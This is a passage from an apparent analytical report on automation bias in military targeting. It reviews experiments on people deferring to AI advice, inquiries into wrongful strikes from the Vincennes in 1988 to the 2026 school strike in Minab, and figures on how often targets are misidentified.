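In those monitoring tasks, people could usually look at the evidence again. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied decisions that people had to make from memory. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Half of the pictures carried an enemy symbol and half a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

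After the participant's first answer, a robot gave its opinion. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had described itself as able to process such images but fallible. In fact, it agreed with half of the first answers and disagreed with the rest, regardless of whether they were correct. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

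The first experiment had 135 students, and the second had 423 people online.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed their identification when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Changed it when the robot agreed** | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| **Accuracy of first answers** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Accuracy after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants changed their decisions about whether to fire about as often as they changed their identifications. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants gave way to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a machine that displayed its opinion in a text box in 65.1%. That similarity makes the result more relevant to targeting software, which doesn't have a face.

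People's confidence in their own answers mattered more. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at about 66, compared with about 50 for those who changed it. People who rated the robot as more intelligent also changed their answers more often. Participants were somewhat less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", so Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back.

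The numbers are alarming, but the participants had some reason to defer to the robot. The symbol had disappeared, so they could not check it, and they never learned whether an answer was right. Someone who is half sure, and who believes that the robot has analysed the same pictures, may reasonably prefer its answer. The participants' real error was to underrate themselves, since they were right about 70% of the time but felt little more than half sure.

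Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to model how a military classifies images or identifies targets. An analyst can usually reopen the image of a suspected launcher, but the participants were closer to someone who receives a name and a score without the records behind them.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

A larger experiment used a task that a junior soldier might be given. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After practicing on five aircraft with feedback, they judged ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Some features were partly or completely hidden.

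In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and the text described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted half of their first answers. If participants switched only when contradicted, they did so in about 46% of disagreements, less often than in the missile experiment.

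Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a modest amount, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and experts know its limits.

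The curve has two weaknesses as evidence of automation bias. Switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so the fall from 25% to 16% could mean that experts resisted more bad advice or refused more good advice. The curve is also based on few people at the expert end. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

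Participants were also bad at the task, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft (53%), when guessing would give 50%. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart lose little by taking advice. Participants who did better on the practice aircraft switched less often, by about one percentage point for each additional aircraft identified correctly.

### West Point cadets

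To find out whether soldiers differ, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated correct advice from incorrect advice and used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer.

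The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

These rates understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it could only mislead people whose first answer was right. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), then among those who started with the right answer, wrong advice changed the minds of about 11% of cadets and 35% of the public, a wider gap than the original rates show.

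Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the AI part of this explanation, since neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who accepted wrong advice. Practice scores did not predict it either, although a score based on five aircraft is only a rough measure of skill. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, and those who did may have been more careful than their classmates.

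The paper also reports that cadets rejected good advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that both groups did so much more often than they accepted bad advice. This is doubtful because, if only about half of the advice was right, those figures mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations.

The way the researchers counted probably explains it, because they recorded advice as followed only if the person changed an answer. If someone correctly called an aircraft friendly and the software agreed, that person had nothing to change and would seem to count as rejecting good advice. The paper describes a search for advice that contradicted the first answer, but its totals are about what you would expect if every easy round with AI advice was included. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and about 45% of those rounds came with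 AI advice. That makes around 1,580 rounds, and the paper reports 1,592. The comparison of wrong advice doesn't have this problem.

The cadets probably resemble future targeting staff more than the other participants do, but they were students answering a roughly 12-minute survey. They were not tired, had no commander waiting and had not spent a long time using a system that was usually right. The design also could not measure errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a threat because the machine gave no alert.

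### When people give way and when they refuse

The rates at which people accepted bad advice vary widely.

| Participants | What the researchers counted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **423 people online, missile task** | Random advice that contradicted the first answer | 67.3% |
| **135 students, missile task** | Random advice that contradicted the first answer | 58.3% |
| **8 students, gauge task** | False alarms | 35% |
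| **702 members of the public, aircraft task** | Wrong AI advice, easy rounds | 18.2% |
| **236 cadets, aircraft task** | Wrong AI advice, easy rounds | 8.3% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because about a third of the random advice in the missile task was right by chance and the aircraft figures include people whose first answer was already wrong. But people deferred to the advice most often when they had no evidence left to examine, and less often when a gauge or the shape of a wing could settle the question. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the lack of evidence was the cause, but this explanation fits the finding that people deferred mainly when they were unsure.

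People refuse good advice under different conditions. In the gauge experiment, students whose alarm missed many failures reported a failure in 18% of the trials in which the alarm had correctly stayed silent. They had learned to distrust its silence and overcorrected. Seeing errors thus makes people sceptical in a way that a warning about fallibility, like the robot's, apparently does not.

How people respond to machine advice also depends on the type of question. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of machine advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a machine could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the advice blindly, and some who agreed with it credited their own reasoning. Their doubts weren't necessarily excessive, because a moral dilemma has no agreed answer against which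 to score the advice. But the study suggests that an officer might resist software's recommendation to strike a vehicle and still accept its label for that vehicle, even though the label may determine whether the vehicle is struck.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. Wolfe's team interrupted long periods when targets were rare with short bursts when targets were common and observers received feedback. The observers then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

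An airport may accept the extra false alarms, because each one leads only to a bag search. The same method could be dangerous when used with analysts who propose targets, because an analyst who is readier to report a launcher is also more likely to mistake a lorry for one. Other methods have also reduced misses, such as larger rewards for rare targets (*Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, 2023) and false feedback that exaggerates how many targets people miss, but they might have the same drawback. An army could instead apply the method to the software's mistakes by adding bursts of known false flags to the review queue. That should make reviewers more willing to reject flags, but these studies did not test it.

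Having two people search together was one of the methods that failed in Wolfe's experiments. Evidence from breast screening is more favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting catch trials (images added to test the reader) did not improve sensitivity to cancers over double screening, which uses a second reader. Neither result measures how many of a machine's false flags a second person would remove.

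Evidence on whether a forced delay improves decisions is mixed. Slower responses did not help in Wolfe's experiments, but Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay reduced the excess caution about rare targets. A delay before people see the machine's answer may help more, because it makes them form their own view. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or advice that appears only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which interventions that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust. But in Holbrook and colleagues' own missile task, participants took as long as they liked to give an answer before they heard the robot's, and most still deferred to the robot. Extra time seems to help little when people have no evidence to examine.

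**Displayed confidence.** In the nine-country survey, describing an AI aid as extensively tested raised the rate at which people switched their answers by less than two percentage points. The cadets responded more, changing 8.5% of their answers after advice from a source described as extensively tested and 4.6% after advice from one described as still in testing, whether the source was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had assigned the descriptions independently of whether the advice was right, so trusting the better-sounding source did not help the cadets. The experiment shows that trained people pay attention to such labels, which helps only if the labels are accurate and otherwise does harm. Simpson's Air Force program had 90% confidence but about 25% accuracy, so it would have most misled the people who paid the most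 attention to its confidence score.

**Changes to the display.** Analysts sometimes miss a target because they never look at the part of the image that contains it. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) cites an estimate that radiologists inspect only about half of an image before concluding that it shows no lesion. Showing an image in segments, one after another, improved search accuracy. The article mentions military operators searching for sea-floor mines as possible users. This method would help analysts find targets that software has missed, but it would help less with checking a flag, which already directs them to one spot. For wrong flags, Romeo and Conti, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, favour designs that prompt people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust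 more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

**Training.** The cadets' results are encouraging, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. A better test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of soldiers, then give everyone the same mixture of good and bad advice. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue on philosophical grounds, without an experiment, that armies should develop soldiers' practical judgment, which they regard as a finite resource that can't be reduced to rules.

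In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took the aid away. In one of the three experiments, their errors did not decline during the unaided phase, and the bias spread to ambiguous images. An army therefore could not assume that analysts would recover their own judgment after a week without the software.

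## Inquiries into wrongful attacks, from 1988 to 2026

The experiments on machine advice used invented cases with known answers. Inquiries examine real attacks that went wrong, and investigators can sometimes use recordings, logs and statements to work out what a screen displayed and what the people watching it believed. Their findings explain individual failures in far more detail than an accuracy figure can. But militaries rarely investigate attacks that seemed to go well, so inquiries can't show how often such failures happen.

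The first three of the four cases below did not involve modern machine learning. The cruiser Vincennes and the Patriot air-defence system used rules that engineers had written, and in Uruzgan people watched drone video without a classifier. Only the fourth case, the attack on a school in Minab, involved Maven, and people close to the investigation disagree about how much the software contributed.

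### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines data from radar and other sensors, had tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. The plane was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing when the ship fired its missiles.

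The crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving towards them. An operator had picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment set to the range of the airport, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The plane didn't answer the ship's warnings, several of which went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. Crew members then began calling out that the plane was descending and gaining speed, and placed it at about 7,800 feet.

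Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's inquiry, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress had played a major part in the false reports, along with "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously bend new information to fit what they expect. The displays made this easier because the large screens did not show altitude. An operator had to read it from a small monitor and compare successive numbers to tell whether a plane was rising or falling.

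The captain also had little time. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The commander of a nearby frigate, the Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. Unlike the captain, he was not in a gun battle, and his crew was not wrongly reporting that the aircraft was descending.

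Later analysts, including Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma in 2001, pointed to another possible cause. When the ships' systems merged their data, the airliner received a new track number, and its old number went to an American plane that was descending elsewhere. Anyone who entered the old number would have read accurate figures about the wrong aircraft, so the operators may not have imagined the descent. In both explanations people misread correct output, but the remedies differ. Practice under stress might prevent scenario fulfilment, but only a change to the software or its procedures would stop the system from reassigning track numbers between aircraft.

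### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews made the opposite mistake by trusting the Patriot system when it was wrong. Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Its software classifies each object on its radar by features such as speed, altitude and flight path.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the jet did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The crew believed a missile was diving at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April the Patriot system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and crews fired missiles in response, killing the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

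The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had, so a descending jet could match them. The board thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system, with little practice in recognising a false alarm. The battery was also still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so it had a limited view of other air traffic.

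In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about Patriot as a whole. The system operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This design would suit a missile attack too heavy for people to keep up with. But in the war, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

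This is another example of the base-rate problem. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. Iraq is not known to have fired any anti-radiation missiles. If it fired none, every alarm of that type was false, however low the false positive rate. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

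### Uruzgan, 2010

Early on 21 February 2010, an American Predator drone began following three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, while American special forces operated nearby. The drone's crew was in Nevada, and analysts watching the same video were in Florida. More than three hours later, helicopters fired on the convoy and killed as many as 23 civilians.

People interpreted the video without help from software. It showed vehicles, people getting in and out, and shapes that might have been weapons. The crew counted the passengers as men of fighting age and took ordinary behaviour, such as stopping to pray, as a sign that they were insurgents. American forces had also intercepted radio messages about Taliban fighters gathering, and staff assumed the messages were about the convoy. The video and the messages seemed to support each other, although no one had established that they were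 connected.

The analysts in Florida typed messages saying they could see children. The crew doubted this, and by the time the information reached the ground commander, the children were described as "adolescents", a word that different people took to mean different ages.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's investigation, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the Predator crew and criticised command posts for failing to analyse the information they received. The journalists Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel reported in 2011 that Air Force and Army officials also saw information overload as a cause. The crew was watching video while taking part in dozens of text and radio exchanges, and did not pay enough attention to the reports of children.

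Overload probably contributed, but it can't explain everything. The crew noticed the first reports of children and argued against them, so the information was not simply lost among other messages. The drone followed the convoy for more than three hours, so the total time was not short, but the additional video and messages didn't lead anyone to reconsider what the convoy was. A classifier that drew a box around each child might have made the reports harder to dismiss, if the crew trusted it more than they trusted the analysts.

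### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. AP, which reconstructed the attack from interviews, videos and satellite images, reports that the school lay in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had once been part of that base. Staff were already sending the children home because of news that bombs were falling on Tehran, and some parents were on their way. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound.

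There is no final count of the dead. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the number at 156. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian casualties, spent months identifying victims from public sources and named 157. Iranian state media gave higher numbers, which news organisations have reported differently. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) relayed a count of at least 175. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, by the CNN reporter Zachary Cohen, gives figures that add up to 182.

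| Count | Who made it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| **156** | Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, among others |
| **157 to 168** | Airwars, in AP | 157 named people, 123 of them children |
| **168** | Iranian state media, in AP | All the dead |
| **At least 175** | Iranian state media, in The Washington Post | All the dead, "many of them children" |
| **182** | Iranian state media, in Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |

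Part of the disagreement may come from the number 168, which AP gives as the total and Cohen as the number of children. Airwars' list is the best documented because it names each person, but it is a minimum, since the blast left some remains unrecognisable and Iran restricted access to the site. The list also rules out any explanation in which only a few people died, so the uncertainty about the count does not affect the questions about targeting.

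### Seven years of missed corrections

The databases that American planners used still described the building as a naval facility, although satellite images taken over more than a decade showed otherwise. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that the school and the base formed a single compound in images from 2013, but that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Erfan's newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, says that an image from 2018 also showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

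An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

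The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old. The entry for Minab was therefore unlikely to be the only outdated one.

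The military also keeps lists of places it should not attack, such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm until 2025, told AP that staff knew these lists were out of date, and that work on updating them stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the size of Bryant's office. With a current list, staff might have caught the mistake even if the target database stayed wrong, but only if whoever maintained the list had learned that the school existed.

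### The warnings and the missing check

CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them. According to Cohen, two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

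This is the most serious allegation against the commanders, but it comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has said how many targets had warnings. If the platform attached a warning to nearly every entry in Iran, the one on the Minab entry would have done little to help staff decide which buildings to check first. Staff may have learned to disregard the warnings, as with the gauge alarm in the previous section. If only a few dozen entries had warnings, bypassing them would be much harder to excuse.

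Staff could also check the entry through target vetting, a formal process that American doctrine leaves to the commander's discretion. The Decoder reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but that it's unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

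Central Command either skipped vetting, which is designed to catch this kind of error, or vetted the target and missed the error, perhaps because the vetters consulted the same database or the same old images. An army could address the first problem by making vetting compulsory, but that would do little about the second unless vetters also had to obtain new evidence. Bryant told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common in operations, but that a targeter should treat the first image as only the start of the work.

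Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that in recent years American forces had added other safeguards, including several independent sources for each target and teams that advised on civilians near targets. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, the Pentagon had since cut roughly 90% of its staff working to reduce civilian harm, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists assessed the site in Minab before the strike. A full team could not have studied every target in detail, but a specialist who looked at a recent picture of the site would probably have recognised a playground.

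### What official investigators have found

President Trump initially blamed Iran for the strike. Within two weeks, a preliminary American assessment had found the US at fault, according to an official cited in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). By then the Pentagon had also opened a formal investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command.

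Cohen reports that the general submitted the findings to Central Command in April. The military normally also asks the Defense Intelligence Agency to review all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had ordered such a review. An official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace it, and that the investigation took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Cohen's other sources said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with the people involved, although those interviews might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes avoid the same mistake.

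In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (*Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, according to AP.

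The most detailed official findings so far come from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel created by the UN Human Rights Council. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack when it struck the school. It reached the same conclusion about a US strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the day of the school attack. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission as concluding that the US aimed at the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission found no evidence that the school had a military use.

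The mission's quoted words support the claim that the missiles were aimed at the school building and did not stray from the base, but they don't say that planners knew children were inside. Only in that limited sense do they support some coverage's claim that the US intentionally targeted the school. The mission called the US reckless. According to *UN Report* (2026), it noted that civil society groups considered failures of verification, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation.

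These findings also have limits. In *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, Yeung (2026) reports that Iran did not let the investigators into the country and answered only about a quarter of their requests for information. The US government did not reply to them, and a State Department official later dismissed their report as not credible. The investigators could establish from images and debris what happened to the building, but they had no access to Maven's logs. Reuters also reports that, according to the mission, the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. American officials instead describe an old entry for a naval facility. Both accounts could be true, but confirming this would require the American logs.

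### Whether AI was to blame

Soon after the strike, critics suspected that AI had chosen the school. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one. A week later, Albergotti's Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) set out this view in more detail. But Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, listed overreliance on AI among the causes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what those people said about Maven.

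| | Semafor, March 2026 | Bloomberg, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sources** | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | People involved in the Pentagon's internal review |
| **How the site was selected** | Probably from a target list compiled over decades | Maven recommended it, using records that still called it a Revolutionary Guard facility |
| **Why nobody stopped the strike** | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Old intelligence, staff cuts, and too much trust in Maven under time pressure |
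| **Role of AI** | Not to blame, and might have prevented the mistake | One of several causes |

The two accounts agree more than their headlines suggest. Both say that people had left a wrong label in the records, and neither says that software mistook a picture of a school for one of a naval base. Semafor's sources mainly explained where the error came from, while Bloomberg's also explained why it was still there when the missiles were launched. Maven could also have recommended the site if it came from an old target list, by taking it from that list and ranking it for attack on the first day.

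Semafor and Bloomberg disagree about how much Maven mattered. Semafor's sources said that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, not for fixed sites it had already identified. Bloomberg reported that Maven helped build the first day's target list and that some staff at Central Command put too much confidence in its recommendations. Some staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do.

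Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point. Semafor published its article 18 days after the strike, and much of it describes what usually happens, in phrases such as "would have been" and "it's likely". Bloomberg's sources had taken part in a review that included interviews with the staff concerned. But they were also anonymous, and a military institution may benefit from placing some of the blame on a contractor's software. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

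This evidence does not support blaming either AI alone or human judgment alone. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the Pentagon has published no findings, and Bloomberg's sources described several compounding failures. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, it is still unclear whether that person had any reason to question what Maven displayed.

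### Why a stale entry is a different kind of error

Overfitting and image misclassification are both failures of a model. In Minab, according to the available accounts, the wrong label was already in the database, and no model produced it. The label was presumably right when someone entered it, and became wrong after the building changed. In NATO doctrine's terms, the location was correct but the function was wrong, as with the hypothetical barracks that became a clinic.

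This difference affects which remedies could work. Retraining every image model in Maven would not change the database entry. A test of how well Maven retrieves information would also have missed the problem, because software that copied the entry perfectly would score 100%. Agreement between Maven and the database would not show that the entry was correct, because Maven got its information from the database.

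Albergotti reports that human reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can send doubtful ones to software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. This might have helped at Minab, but it's unclear whether anyone requested it. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to, because they would request a comparison only if they suspected the site had changed. Routinely comparing images of every site would avoid this problem. An ordinary internet search might also have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

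The way the military used its software may therefore still be at fault, even if the original mistake was human. A tool can pass on an old error and make the information look more recent or better supported than it is. If Maven displayed the site on a current map, beside other targets and with a priority attached, an officer could easily have assumed that someone had checked it recently. Staff who expected Maven to flag stale data would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was current. This is an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the experiment with West Point cadets could not measure.

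### How speed can let an old error through

The building had changed about ten years before the strike, the analyst wrote the note in 2019, and staff had years of peacetime to correct the entry, so haste did not create the error. Slower targeting on 28 February would not by itself have connected the two databases.

Speed can affect whether anyone checks a target again. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. If staff used to spend those hours opening each file and looking at its images, they lost a chance to notice the playground. The order for a large assault came in the last days of February, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

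Suppose a list contains 1,000 targets, ten of which are out of date. A proper check takes 30 minutes and catches 90% of stale entries. (All these figures are invented.)

| What staff check | Staff time | Stale entries left |
|---|---|---|
| **Every target** | 500 hours | 1 |
| **100 targets chosen at random** | 50 hours | About 9 |
| **200 targets with age warnings, which include 8 of the 10 stale ones** | 100 hours | About 3 |
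| **None** | 0 hours | 10 |

Checking every target would take fifty people ten hours each, which is a lot of work just before a war but possible for a large military. If staff have less time, they can follow the warnings, which in this example removes about seven of the ten errors for a fifth of the effort. The allegation that commanders bypassed the warnings therefore matters more than the software's speed, because they would have given up the available check that took the least effort.

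The commander can also shorten the target list. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Faster software gives analysts more time for each check only if commanders do not lengthen the list to match.

### Changes to Maven since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software since February, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more public information about civilian activity near targets, and tightened its procedures for reviewing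 and updating planned targets before a strike.

These changes address the type of error that led to the Minab attack. Public information is especially valuable because it doesn't come from the military database, so it can reveal a wrong entry. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing the database with services such as Google Maps and having a person review any conflict.

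The threshold for such a flag can be low, because a false alarm leads only to a check and perhaps a delay. In the example above, suppose the new software flags nine of the ten stale entries and also 10% of the 990 sound ones. Staff would have to check 108 targets, which would take 54 hours instead of 500, and about two stale entries would remain. Nobody has published the real rates. The software might find little about a village school with no website, and an enemy could post false information to make a real base look civilian.

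The new flags are only warnings, and staff can bypass them unless Central Command requires someone to resolve each flag before a strike. The old platform reportedly had warnings too. Reviewers who know that Maven looks for inconsistencies may also check unflagged targets less carefully than before, although some of the staff who handled the Minab target apparently believed that Maven was already looking for them.

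Pentagon officials say that human commanders decide on strikes and that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own. Maven also can't correct the authoritative databases. If it detects that a listed barracks has become a school, a person still has to change the entry in MIDB, or the next system that draws on the database will present the building as a barracks again.

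## Strike records and the comparison with human error

An inquiry can explain why a single attack went wrong, but finding out whether machine recommendations make wrongful attacks more or less common requires counts of such attacks with and without the software. A wrongful attack here means one on people or places that staff mistook for a military target. People were mistaking civilians for fighters long before Maven existed, so it is fairer to compare the software's record with theirs than with a standard of zero errors.

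### How often people misidentify targets

The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that works for the US military, has studied about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) divides them by cause into collateral damage, in which forces attack a real military target and also harm civilians, and misidentification, in which they attack civilians they mistake for the target. American forces in Afghanistan had assumed the civilian harm they caused was collateral damage, but CNA found misidentification was the cause about half the time.

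That figure is a share of harmful incidents, not of all strikes. If 40 of 1,000 strikes harmed civilians, and 20 of those 40 were misidentifications, the share would be half, but the error rate per strike would be only 2%.

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, found a much lower share in military records from Iraq and Syria. The newspaper obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of reported civilian casualties between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of them credible, meaning that an airstrike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases, and in 35 they located the exact impact area and found survivors or witnesses.

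| Origin | What it covers | Share involving misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| **CNA** | Incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan | About half |
| **Pentagon records** | 216 credible cases in Iraq and Syria | 4% |
| **The New York Times's visits** | Casualty sites | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of deaths and injuries |

The 4% is about nine cases. If the 17% refers to the 35 sites with survivors or witnesses, it is six cases, and with so few cases the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 33%.

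At the sites reporters visited, failure to detect civilians was more common than misidentification. It was a factor in 37% of credible cases and accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. Software better at detecting civilians might therefore have prevented more harm in that war than software better at recognising fighters.

Misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance. Khan often attributes it to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. In November 2016, for example, an American task force received a report of an explosives factory in a Syrian village. Its operators saw white bags in a compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. They bombed a truck, mistook the flashes that followed for exploding munitions, and then bombed buildings in the compound. A military review found no ammonium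 nitrate. The flashes were reflections from a nearby building, and six months of images indicated that the compound was probably a cotton gin. The review counted two civilian deaths, while online reports put the number at nine.

### Why misidentifications go uncounted

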